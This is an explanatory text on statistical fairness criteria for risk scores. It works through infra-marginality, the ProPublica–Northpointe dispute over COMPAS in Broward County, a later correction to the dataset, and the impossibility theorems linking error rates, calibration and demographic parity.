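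False positive rates are infra-marginal too. A defendant with risk *r* has a probability of 1 − *r* of being harmless. The expected number of harmless people in jail is the sum of 1 − *r* over everyone the court detains, and the expected number of harmless people in total is the same sum over the whole group. The false positive rate is the first number divided by the second. For group A it is (375 × 0.2) / (375 × 0.2 + 125 × 0.6 + 500 × 0.9), or 75/600. The court could move its threshold anywhere between 40% and 80% without changing this rate. But the rate changes whenever the mix of people in the group changes, even if the court treats each person as before.

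Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example where this leads to an absurd result. Suppose prosecutors start to pursue petty drug offences, mostly against Black people who pose little risk of violence, and courts release all of them before trial. The policy arguably harms Black people, yet their false positive rate falls because its denominator now includes more harmless defendants. If police arrested another 1,000 low-band people from group A, 900 of whom would not reoffend, the invented court would release them all, and its false positive rate for group A would drop from 12.5% to 5%.

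Corbett-Davies and Goel's other example is diabetes screening. They estimate that 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have diabetes and, following earlier work, take it to be worth testing anyone with a risk of at least 1.5%. Under that rule, doctors would test 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of white Americans without it. To equalise these rates, doctors would have to skip some Asian American patients who ought to have the test or give it to some white patients who do not need it. Either change would harm patients and help nobody. This is a convincing case against equal false positive rates in screening, where the same patient bears the burden of the test and receives the benefit. It is less decisive for detention, because a defendant loses his liberty for other people's safety and did not choose the threshold.

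Corbett-Davies and Goel also prove that if risk varies smoothly in each group, the best decision rule has unequal false positive rates for almost every possible combination of risk distributions. Here "almost every" means that a combination drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception. The theorem is only about exact equality. The gap could be one percentage point or twenty, so the theorem does not by itself justify a large one.

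Hardt and colleagues attribute unequal error rates partly to poor information. They argue that a score makes more mistakes about a group when its inputs predict that group's behaviour less well, and that requiring equal rates gives the decision-maker a reason to collect better data. This fits their credit scores, which predicted less well for minorities, but not the risk scores in Broward County. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated that a randomly chosen reoffender there had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% of the time among white defendants. The score was therefore about equally informative for both groups, despite the large gap in false positive rates. The simulated score in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is also equally informative about both groups, but its false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3% at a 50%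 threshold.

Worse information can lower a group's false positive rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the Broward scores of Black defendants by merging high-risk and low-risk people and giving them all the average score. This pushed scores towards the middle and left fewer people above the threshold. The false positive rates became equal when the score for Black defendants was hardly better than chance, at 57% on the same measure. The Black defendants still in jail at that point would be there through bad luck rather than because they were the riskiest. An incentive to equalise false positive rates therefore does not always encourage good prediction. Equalized odds is harder to satisfy in this way, because blurring also leaves fewer reoffenders above the threshold, which raises the false negative rate.

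If fair treatment means one threshold for everyone, we can measure how far a court departs from it. In *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019) count the share of people whose decision differs from the one that a single threshold on their true risk would give. In the invented court, with a 50% threshold, this share is 7.5% under equal false positive rates and 12.5% under demographic parity. But the calculation requires everyone's true risk, which Biswas and colleagues acknowledge is often unavailable in bail and lending.

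### What a uniform threshold can hide

The argument from infra-marginality assumes that the risk estimates for both groups are as good as the available information allows. If they are not, a court can apply one threshold to everyone and still discriminate.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a malicious official who wants to release all white defendants. Among both Black and white defendants, 20% would reoffend. The official uses prior arrests and similar facts to sort Black defendants into three categories with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but he ignores those facts for white defendants and gives them all a risk of 20%. He then detains everyone whose risk is above 30%, which includes some Black defendants and no white defendants. The score is still calibrated, since 20% of the people labelled 20% reoffend in either group, and the threshold is the same for everyone.

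Error rates would reveal this, because the official's false positive rate for white defendants is zero and his false negative rate for them is 100%. He could reply that error rates are infra-marginal and that the gap only reflects different risk distributions, and formally he would be right. But this reply is good only if the distributions come from an honest use of the evidence.

Lenders used the same method in redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Suppose that Black and white residents of the same ZIP code default equally often, but Black applicants mostly live in ZIP codes with high default rates. A bank that looks only at ZIP codes has a calibrated score, yet it can turn down nearly all Black applicants, including those whose income and credit history would have qualified them. The bank ignores information about people in order to harm their group, while the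 official does so to favour theirs. In both cases, ignoring information moves people's scores towards their group's average, which helps them if that average is on the lenient side of the threshold and hurts them if it is not.

This can happen without anyone intending it. When Corbett-Davies and Goel added measurement error to the age and body mass index of Asian patients in their diabetes data, the new risk scores were still calibrated, but the share of Asian patients above the testing threshold rose from 81% to 97%. COMPAS is another example, though its scores are not calibrated by sex. It does not take sex into account, and in Broward County about 55% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with about 65% of men. A judge who detained everyone with a score of 7 or more would hold women to a stricter standard than men while appearing to treat them the same.

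Corbett-Davies and colleagues know of no evidence that any organisation has deliberately left out information in this way. But they found that an ordinary statistical model predicted violent reoffending in Broward County somewhat better than COMPAS, so the makers of COMPAS had not used all the predictive information in the data.

Hardt and colleagues prove that an outsider may be unable to detect the trick from statistics alone. They construct one situation in which the score combines a person's record with his group membership, or with a stand-in for it such as the language he speaks at home. In a second situation, the score uses only his wealth, which differs between the groups and directly affects whether he repays. Most people would find the first score more objectionable, yet the statistics for score, outcome and group are identical in both situations, so no test that uses only those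 three can tell them apart. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat unequal error rates as grounds for a closer look, not as proof of unfairness. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also recommend inspecting the algorithm as well as its decisions, so the two camps disagree less about audits than about what a court should do afterwards.

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) examines whether the share of people from one group steadily rises or steadily falls as risk rises. This was approximately true in their data on loans, law students, police stops and COMPAS. They suggest that if it isn't true, one might wonder whether decision-makers are ignoring important facts to hide discrimination. The malicious official would fail this check, because white defendants make up none of the people at 10% risk, some of those at 20% and none of those at 40%. An honest score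 could also fail if one group's behaviour really is harder to predict.

### The harm to people wrongly flagged

Even when the score is calibrated, explaining the gap in error rates does not help the people it harms. A defendant from group A who would not reoffend can accept that the court used the same threshold for everyone and still object that he bears the burden of the court's uncertainty because he resembles people who do reoffend. This harm exists whether or not it makes equal error rates morally required.

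Hardt and colleagues want to shift this "burden of uncertainty" from the group to the decision-maker. Their rule does this in lending, because the bank loses profit when its predictions are poor and can spend money to improve them. But a court that equalises false positive rates loses nothing. In the invented court, the burden falls on the 45 additional harmless people from group B who go to jail, and on the victims of the 30 additional reoffenders whom the court releases. The court could avoid jailing those 45 people by lowering group A's false positive rate to 3.6%. It would then detain only 107 of the 375 people in group A's high band, and about 214 of the 268 it released would reoffend.

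Corbett-Davies and colleagues propose other ways to reduce the harm while keeping a single threshold. A court could gather more information about defendants to make fewer mistakes about everyone, although Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a few facts usually provide most of the predictive power. It could raise the threshold, which would jail fewer harmless people in every group but allow more crime. Or it could make mistakes less harmful, for example by supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them. If the invented court supervised its 500 high-band defendants, the false positive rates would still be 12.5% and 3.6%, but the 100 people it misjudged would be at home instead of in jail.

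## The dispute over the COMPAS score

Unequal false positive rates became a public issue in May 2016, when the American news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) was biased against Black defendants. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), responded by using ProPublica's published data to argue that the score was fair to both races. Although the two sides agreed on nearly all the numbers, they disagreed about which ones mattered.

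### What COMPAS is and how Broward County used it

In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered the COMPAS questionnaire when they were booked into jail. Software then gave each defendant three scores, for the risk of any new offence, of a violent offence, and of missing a court date. Each score runs from 1 to 10 and ranks the defendant against a local population. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. *Machine Bias*, the original news story (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), reported that the scores also informed the size of a defendant's bond in Fort Lauderdale.

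The COMPAS formula is a trade secret. The questionnaire has 137 items, including one about how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of the items concern the defendant's needs and are not used in the prediction, though critics have sometimes described all 137 as inputs to the risk score. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) examines the company's documentation, which lists five inputs to the general score, none of them race: current age, age at first arrest, and sub-scores for criminal involvement, drug use, and education and work.

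### ProPublica's count

Angwin and colleagues began their story with two defendants. One was an 18-year-old Black woman with a few juvenile misdemeanours, arrested after she and a friend briefly took a child's bicycle and scooter. She scored 8. The other was a 41-year-old white man caught shoplifting tools, who had served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. He scored 3. Two years later she had no new charges, and he was in prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

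Any imperfect score will produce pairs like this, so the accusation depends on how often they occur. ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people the county scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. Its reporters searched public court records up to 1 April 2016 for new arrests, matching people by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases and found wrong matches in 3.75%.

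They counted a defendant as reoffending if police arrested him for a new offence within two years, because Northpointe's own guide describes the score as a prediction over two years. They ignored traffic tickets, some breaches of local ordinances, and arrests for missing court. Northpointe's side used the same outcome. They treated a score of 5 or more as a flag, since the guide notes that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. After they removed people without two years of information, 7,214 remained, including these Black and white defendants:

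| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| All | 3,696 | 2,454 |

COMPAS's false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Among defendants with no new arrest, it had flagged 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). Its false negative rate was much higher for white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants low risk.

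ProPublica also fitted a statistical model to test whether other differences between the groups explained the scores. Among people with the same age group, sex, criminal record and later arrest status, Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

A false positive in the table is a person whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk and who then spent two years at liberty without a new arrest. ProPublica did not measure how many of these people the court had held before trial because of the score. The economist Bo Cowgill found some evidence in the same data that the ratings affected bail decisions, which shift at the cutoffs between risk labels.

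### The replies

Northpointe divided the same counts by different totals. Of the 2,174 Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged, 63% had a new arrest, compared with 59% of the 854 white defendants it flagged. ProPublica had also printed these figures, but had not treated them as the test of fairness. By Northpointe's standard, the flag was about equally reliable for both races, and if anything slightly more often wrong for white defendants. Among defendants with low scores, Black defendants were also more likely to have a new arrest, at 35% compared with 29% for white defendants. Barenstein (2019) notes in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* that Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had not reported overall accuracy by race. It was 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants.

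A second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, appeared in September 2016. One of the three worked for the administration of the federal courts. The researchers took their standard, calibration, from educational and psychological testing and applied it to 5,278 Black and white defendants from a slightly smaller file that ProPublica had also released.

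| COMPAS rating | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |
| All | 39% | 52% |

Within each rating, Black and white defendants' rates of new arrest are much closer than they are overall. Flores and colleagues modelled the odds of a new arrest using only age, sex and race, and found them 45% higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. When they added the COMPAS score to the model, the difference shrank to 9% and was no longer statistically significant. The score also ranked people about equally well in both groups. A defendant with a new arrest scored higher than one without 70% of the time among Black defendants and 69% of the time among white defendants.

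This is good evidence that a COMPAS score meant roughly the same thing regardless of the defendant's race. It is weaker evidence that nobody was treated unfairly, since the malicious official who ignored white defendants' records also produced calibrated scores.

Their other objections vary in strength. They pointed out that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scale for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. That is true, but it is mostly an objection to Broward County's decision to use the scale on those defendants. They also thought it odd that ProPublica's model used a later arrest to explain an earlier score. But checking for equal error rates requires comparing the scores of people who went on to do the same thing, which involves no claim about causes. They had a stronger objection to ProPublica's further finding that the score separated high-risk from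 low-risk people less sharply among Black defendants. That difference fell just short of statistical significance in a sample of more than 10,000, where even trivial differences are often significant.

### Moving the cutoff

Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. When they flagged only scores of 8 or more, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, which they describe as a somewhat different pattern. The gap is smaller in percentage points, but the ratio between the rates grew from about two to nearly three, and ProPublica had already reported almost the same rates (16% and 5%). The stricter cutoff also missed 62% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest and 80% of the white ones.

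Chouldechova checked every possible cutoff, using ProPublica's 6,150 Black and white defendants, whose base rates were 51% and 39%. The two groups' predictive values were about equal when the court flagged only scores above 4 or above any higher cutoff. They had to diverge at lower cutoffs, because flagging everybody makes each group's predictive value equal to its base rate. The error rates were unequal across the whole range, so neither side's result depended on a lucky choice of cutoff.

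Chouldechova also doubts that the higher cutoff suits the purpose. Studies she cites estimate that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone, which would be a reason to flag more people. Those estimates depend on a judgement about how bad it is to jail a harmless person, and someone who thinks this is worse than the studies assume could reasonably prefer the higher cutoff.

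### Demographic parity on the same data

Neither ProPublica nor its critics tested for equal selection rates, though the same table provides them. COMPAS flagged 59% of the Black defendants and 35% of the white defendants. In the file that Flores and colleagues used, counting only scores of 8 or more as flags gives rates of 27% and 11%. The score therefore fails demographic parity at either cutoff. Comparing low ratings is more forgiving, but at the lower cutoff Black defendants received them only 63% as often as white defendants, which is still below the four-fifths threshold.

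A perfect predictor would also have failed demographic parity, but with a gap of only 12 points, the difference between the base rates. COMPAS's gap is 24 points. The invented court had the same pattern, with base rates 10 points apart and detention rates 25 points apart. The gap widens because an imperfect score leaves many people near the cutoff, where a modest difference in risk moves many of them across it. Someone who objects to COMPAS's gap could therefore attribute about half of it to the recorded difference in arrests and the other half to the imprecision of the prediction.

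To achieve parity without changing the total number of flags, the county would have had to remove the flag from about 354 Black defendants and flag about 354 more white defendants.

Whether the COMPAS score is fair therefore depends on the measure. It is about fair by predictive value or calibration, but its error rates are unfair to Black defendants who will not reoffend and lenient to white defendants who will. It also fails demographic parity, which ignores whether defendants reoffend, because it flags a larger share of Black defendants.

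### A mistake in the file

In 2019 Barenstein, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission working independently, plotted the defendants in ProPublica's file by the date of their COMPAS screening. The arrest records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody screened after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica had correctly dropped the defendants screened after that date who had no new arrest, but it had kept the 998 who did have one. As a result, everyone in the file who was screened in the last nine months of 2014 was a reoffender.

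This raised the overall two-year rearrest rate to 45.1%, when it should have been 36.2%. Northpointe and Flores and colleagues had worked from ProPublica's files without noticing, and so had many researchers after them. Without the extra 998, the results by race look like this:

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
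| Predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Selection rate | 59% | 57% | 35% | 32% |

ProPublica's central finding still holds after the correction. The false positive rate cannot change, because it covers only people without a new arrest, all of whom were correctly included in the file. The false negative rate barely changes, because the 998 reoffenders had much the same scores as the others. The score also still fails demographic parity, with Black defendants now 1.8 times as likely as white defendants to be flagged, up from 1.7 times.

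Northpointe's defence holds up less well. Only about half of all flagged defendants had a new arrest, and the difference in predictive value between the races widens from four percentage points to six, which is probably too large to be chance, though four could plausibly have been. A flag was a less reliable sign of reoffending for white defendants, so if it was unfair to anyone by this standard, it was unfair to them. The score may still be calibrated, since a calibrated score can produce unequal predictive values at a single cutoff, as it did in the invented court at a 25% threshold. Barenstein redrew several published charts of rearrest rates by score and race, and found lower rates throughout but similar patterns.

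Barenstein notes a further fault in ProPublica's public file on violent reoffending. It leaves out people whose only new arrests were for non-violent offences, when it should count them as not violently reoffending. This inflates the base rate. Flores and colleagues report 17% for violent arrests, whereas the rate calculated from ProPublica's own fuller table is 11%. Pollanen's figure of 17.3% probably comes from the same incomplete file. If so, the share of violence flags that were correct is lower than the 47% calculated from that figure.

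### Age and prior record

Rudin and colleagues criticized a different part of ProPublica's analysis, the model in which race seemed to raise a defendant's score. That model sorted people into three broad age groups. In the Broward data, the median age at screening was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If the score also varies with age within the three groups, some of the effect of youth will appear in the model as an effect of race.

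To find out how the score depends on age, they plotted the raw COMPAS score, before its conversion to a 1–10 rank, against age. The lowest score at each age should belong to people with no other risk factors, so these lowest scores show how much age alone contributes. They fall by 0.056 for each extra year up to about 33 but by only 0.021 past 50, whereas the company's documentation describes a straight line.

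They then subtracted the age component and tried to predict the rest of the score from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the prediction error by only 2% or 3%. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. The two defendants in *Machine Bias* fit this account. The woman was 18 and the man was 41, so age alone would have pushed her score well above his.

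The effect of age can also be tested without guessing the COMPAS formula. In Broward County, a rule that flags everyone aged 24 or younger and nobody else has a false positive rate about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants and a false negative rate about 10 points higher for white defendants. The gaps for COMPAS are about 20 points, so age alone reproduces roughly half of the pattern. Rudin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a simple rule using age and the number of prior offences is as unequal as COMPAS.

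The age rule makes it hard to argue that unequal error rates prove a hidden use of race. The claim about the formula is less secure. Rudin and colleagues had none of the questionnaire answers about work, education or drug use, and after they removed the effect of age, criminal history explained surprisingly little of the remaining score. Something else must account for the rest. They suggest it could be questions that act as proxies for poverty, but only the company can check this.

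Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker argue in "The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction" that the debate over fairness has distracted people from the secrecy of the COMPAS formula. They found defendants whose violence scores look too low for their records, including a man previously charged with attempted murder who got the lowest possible score, and they suspect that staff typed in the wrong data. With over a hundred questions, even a 1% error rate would put a mistake on most forms, and a defendant cannot show that a mistake mattered if he cannot see the calculation. This is a good reason to publish the formula, but publishing it would not end the dispute, because a simple rule based on age is transparent and still has unequal error rates.

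Rudin and colleagues also accuse ProPublica of inconsistency. ProPublica adjusted for age and criminal record in one analysis, and so seemed to accept them as fair grounds for a higher score, but it did not adjust for them when it compared error rates. An alternative is to require equal error rates within each age group. But as Rudin and colleagues acknowledge, any policy that targets the young would still fall more heavily on Black defendants, so anyone using such a test must first decide whether youth is a fair reason to jail somebody.

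### What was left to judgement

The Broward County data show that the gap in error rates is real, that it holds at different cutoffs and after the correction, and that it is not caused by the score working for only one race.

Whether the gap in false positive rates is unfair depends partly on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova considers a policy under which everyone flagged gets the harsher of two penalties. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the average penalty for Black defendants then exceeds the average for white defendants by the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the penalties. If a flag meant 100 more days in jail, Black defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend would serve on average 21 more days than white defendants who did not reoffend. If a flag instead brought help, as with a federal score that probation officers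 use to decide who gets support, the same gap would mean that white defendants who did not reoffend got less help.

Flores and colleagues feared that officials would abandon risk scores and return to unaided judgement, which they believed was less accurate and possibly more biased. ProPublica did not compare COMPAS with judges deciding alone, so its figures do not show whether Broward's defendants would have been better off without the score.

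A better score would not have satisfied both sides either. Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ between two groups, a score that wrongly flags anyone cannot have both equal predictive values and equal error rates at the same cutoff.

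## Why the two standards conflict

In the invented court, equalising both error rates left a gap in detention rates, while equalising detention rates left a gap in false positive rates. No better rule would have closed both gaps, for arithmetic reasons that apply to a judge working alone as much as to an algorithm.

### Three lines of algebra

Let *p* be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate. People who would reoffend are a share *p* of the group, and the court detains a share TPR of them. Everyone else is a share 1 − *p*, and the court detains a share FPR of them. So

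selection rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR.

If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR).

When two groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), the difference between their detention rates equals the difference between their base rates of reoffending multiplied by (TPR − FPR). Demographic parity requires the detention rates to be equal, so a court can satisfy both standards only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. Bargh and colleagues prove the result this way. When TPR equals FPR, the court detains people who would reoffend at the same rate as people who would not, so its decisions carry no information about who would reoffend.

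The invented court's best rule with equal error rates had a TPR of 47.7% and an FPR of 12.8%, a difference of 34.9 points. The base rates differ by 10 points, so the detention rates should differ by a tenth of 34.9, or 3.5 points. The actual rates were 26.7% and 23.3%, which differ by 3.5 points before rounding. To make the detention rates equal too, while keeping the error rates equal, the court would have to detain 250 people chosen at random from each group. Only 175 of those 500 people would have reoffended, compared with 334 under equal error rates alone.

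Better prediction makes this conflict worse, up to a perfect predictor, whose selection rates differ by the whole base-rate gap. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, turn this into a minimum number of mistakes. Suppose a decision has equal error rates, and let *m* be the overall share of people who would reoffend, or who would not, whichever is smaller. The share of wrong decisions is then at least

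*m* × (1 − gap in selection rates / gap in base rates).

In the invented court, *m* is 35%. If the court has equal error rates and no gap in detention rates, at least 35% of its decisions are wrong, and it could do as well by releasing everybody. To have equal error rates and at most 10% wrong decisions, it would have to accept a gap of at least 7 points in detention rates.

### Parity with one equal error rate

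Demographic parity can coexist with equality in one of the two error rates. When the invented court detained 250 people from each group, the false negative rate was 50% in both groups, but the false positive rate was 8.3% in group A and 14.3% in group B. Group B has fewer reoffenders, so if the court detains half of them, it must detain more people who would not reoffend to reach 250. Detained reoffenders made up 20% of group A and 15% of group B, while detained people who would not have reoffended made up 5% of group A and 10% of group B.

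Demographic parity can also hold when error rates differ. In a variant of Bargh and colleagues' mortgage example, the bank preselects 35% of younger and 35% of older applicants, including 30% of the bad payers in each group. It preselects 80% of the good payers among the younger applicants but only 45% among the older ones.

The proof also has a geometric version. If the selection rate is fixed at 25%, the pairs of false positive rate (FPR) and true positive rate (TPR) that produce it form a straight line for each group, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. Each extra point of FPR lowers TPR by 1.5 points in group A and by 2.3 points in group B, where harmless people are a larger share. Because the lines have different slopes, they cross only once, where both rates are 25%, which is the result of selecting people by lottery.

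### Predictive value as a third standard

Northpointe's defence of COMPAS rested on predictive value. Chouldechova connected it to the error rates with a formula that follows from the same counts. For every reoffender whom the court detains, it detains some number of harmless people, and that number is (1 − PV)/PV, where PV is the predictive value. It is also (1 − *p*) × FPR divided by *p* × TPR. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

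FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PV)/PV × TPR.

Under the single threshold, PV was 80% in both groups. The formula gives a false positive rate of 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 12.5%, for group A and 0.429 × 0.25 × 0.333, or 3.6%, for group B. The rate is 3.5 times as high in group A because the odds of reoffending, *p*/(1 − *p*), are 1.56 times as high and the TPR is 2.25 times as high, and these factors multiply.

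The court could remove the factor of 2.25 by detaining the same share of each group's reoffenders, but the factor of 1.56 would remain because it depends only on the base rates. So if base rates differ and predictive values match, at least one error rate must differ. Any COMPAS cutoff with equal predictive values in Broward County would therefore have produced some gap in error rates, but the formula does not justify the particular gap that COMPAS had.

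Matsui Smola and Smola describe an exception. If nobody is wrongly detained, predictive value is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates. A court that detained half of each group's reoffenders and nobody else would meet every condition without predicting perfectly, though no real court can be certain that a given person will reoffend.

Equal predictive values are easier to reconcile with demographic parity. If the invented court detained 125 people from each group, all from the high band, both groups would have a selection rate of 12.5% and a predictive value of 80%. But 34% of the people released from group A would reoffend, compared with 23% from group B. Parity conflicts with equal predictive values only if the risk among released people must also be equal, because the two groups would then need to have the same base rate.

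Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, adds another standard, the ratio of people flagged to people who reoffend. A high ratio means the predictor is harsh on the group. In the invented court under the single threshold, the ratio is 0.94 for group A and 0.42 for group B. Miconi proves that when base rates differ, a predictor that makes both kinds of mistake can satisfy at most one of three standards: equal error rates, equal risk among the flagged and among the unflagged, or equal harshness. A critic can therefore always find a reasonable measure by which a decision-maker looks biased. Miconi also warns against using this mathematical limit to dismiss every observed bias as a mathematical artefact.

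### The same conflict for risk scores

Chouldechova's formula covers yes-or-no flags. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores, which a judge may use without a fixed cutoff. Its three fairness conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who would not reoffend, and the same average score in both groups for people who would.

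Kleinberg and colleagues' result applies broadly because it rests on weak assumptions. They assume that people with the same file have the same risk, whatever their group. The rule sorts people into bins by their files and may split people with identical files at random. It can use the true risk for every file, which no court has. A file may reveal the person's group, so the result also covers rules that use race openly.

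The proof is short enough to carry out on the invented court. Let *x* be the average score of people who would not reoffend and *y* the average score of people who would, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. In a calibrated score, the scores in a group add up to its number of reoffenders. Group A has 600 harmless people and 400 reoffenders, and group B has 700 and 300, so

600*x* + 400*y* = 400

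700*x* + 300*y* = 300.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *y* − *x* = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so *x* must be 0 and *y* must be 1, which makes the score a perfect predictor. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and other solutions would exist, such as scoring everyone at the base rate. Perfect prediction and equal base rates are the only exceptions.

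The invented score is calibrated, so it must fail one of the balance conditions. Reoffenders have an average score of 66% in group A and 48% in group B. People who do not reoffend have almost the same average score in both groups, 22.5% and 22.1%, but the court's single threshold led it to detain 12.5% of them in one group and 3.6% in the other. Equal average scores therefore do not guarantee equal error rates once a court applies a threshold.

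A court that insists on calibration can still equalise one of the two averages. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, in *On Fairness and Calibration*, start from the most accurate calibrated score available for each group. They pick some members at random from the group with the better average and replace their scores with that group's base rate. The score stays calibrated because people picked at random reoffend at the base rate.

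To lower the average score of group A's reoffenders from 66% to 48%, the invented court would have to replace the scores of a randomly chosen 68% of group A with 40%. This would raise the average score of people in group A who would not reoffend from 22.5% to 34%, opening a new gap between the groups. Pleiss and colleagues prove that, given the available scores, no calibrated alternative has lower error. They find this unsatisfactory because few people would accept coin tosses in criminal justice, and they suggest that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates.

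Matsui Smola and Smola describe what happens to a score that must meet two standards at once when base rates differ. They require parity and equal error rates to hold at every possible threshold.

| Standards required together | What the score must be |
|---|---|
| Parity and equal error rates | Uninformative about reoffending |
| Equal error rates and calibration | A perfect predictor |
| Parity and calibration | No such score exists |

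The last row holds because a calibrated score averages 40% in group A and 30% in group B, while demographic parity at every threshold would make the averages equal.

Greater accuracy affects the first two rows in opposite ways. Miconi points out that improving a predictor makes equal error rates and equal predictive values more compatible, because the terms that depend on base rates are multiplied by an error rate. Demographic parity, which he does not include among his standards, becomes less compatible with equal error rates as accuracy improves, because the gap in a court's detention rates approaches the full gap in base rates.

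### An earlier dispute about tests

Researchers on educational and employment tests had much the same argument in the 1960s and 1970s. They proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once, as Matsui Smola and Smola recount.

In 1971 the psychologist Robert Thorndike proposed that each group should get places in proportion to the number of its members who would succeed, which is Miconi's ratio applied to a decision that benefits people. Richard Darlington compared several definitions of fairness the same year and found that they conflict. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that applicants who would succeed should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. Hardt and colleagues proposed the same standard in 2016 and called it equal opportunity.

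Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick objected in 1976 that rules like Thorndike's contradict themselves, because applying the same rule to rejections gives a different answer. If the invented court detained 286 people from group A and 214 from group B, it would detain 71 people for every 100 reoffenders in each group. But it would release 119 people for every 100 harmless people in group A, and only 112 in group B. A court following this rule would have to decide whether to apply it to detentions or releases. Equal error rates avoid this problem, because switching from detentions to releases only swaps the two rates.

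### Why a longer checklist does not settle the matter

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of standards, even compatible ones, can certify that a decision is fair under a demanding definition of fairness. They call this the Pokémon theorem, after the game whose players try to catch every creature.

These criteria compare averages between two groups, such as the share of people detained or the average number of convictions. Suppose everyone in one group has two convictions, while half of the other group have none and half have four. Both groups average two convictions, but the convictions are distributed differently. Adding a criterion for the spread of convictions would detect this difference, but other pairs of groups match on both average and spread and still differ in some other way.

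The general proof works by counting equations and unknowns. For a list of *m* criteria, we divide people into *m* + 2 types and look for a change in how common each type is in one group that leaves the average for each criterion the same. The proportions must still add up to 100%, so there are *m* + 1 equations in *m* + 2 unknowns, and a nonzero change always exists. The two groups then satisfy every criterion on the list even though they contain the types in different proportions, and some further criterion will reveal the difference. Unlike the earlier proofs, this one does not depend on unequal base rates.

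The theorem matters less for courts than its name suggests, because it requires data that can take infinitely many values. The invented score takes only three, so comparing the shares of each group in the high and medium bands is enough to show whether the two groups have the same distribution of scores. For a ten-point score like COMPAS, nine such comparisons would be enough.

Matsui Smola and Smola use "fairness" to mean that the groups' data are identical in every respect, so a difference in average age counts as unfairness even if no decision depends on age. They accept that whether a remaining difference matters depends on the application, and they leave aside standards that concern individuals or causes. A court that has a reason to care about false positives can still check them, but a passed check does not show that nothing else is wrong. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had already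 shown this for calibration with their example of a malicious official.

A short list of criteria can also remove most of the difference between groups. Matsui Smola and Smola computed the best possible criteria for three datasets and measured how much of the difference remained after applying them. Reducing it to 10% of its original size took two criteria in the Broward County data, 12 in American income data and 30 in Californian census data. These criteria were the mathematically best directions for comparing the groups, though, and a court or legislature would not think of writing them down as standards.

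### How nearly the standards can hold

Few people demand exact equality from a real court, so the practical question is how large the gaps have to be.

For parity and equal error rates, Matsui Smola and Smola give a simple answer. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the two gaps in error rates must be at least

gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR),

where TPR and FPR are those of either group. If the base rates differ by 10 points and the court detains 70% of reoffenders and 10% of harmless people, the gaps must add up to at least 6 points. The court could put all 6 into its detention rates or divide them. A flag about as informative as COMPAS would need gaps of only about 3.5 points in total in Broward County, where COMPAS's own gaps add up to about 45. So this particular conflict explains little of COMPAS's disparity. Most of it comes from applying the same cutoff to everyone, and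 reducing it would mean giving Black and white defendants different cutoffs.

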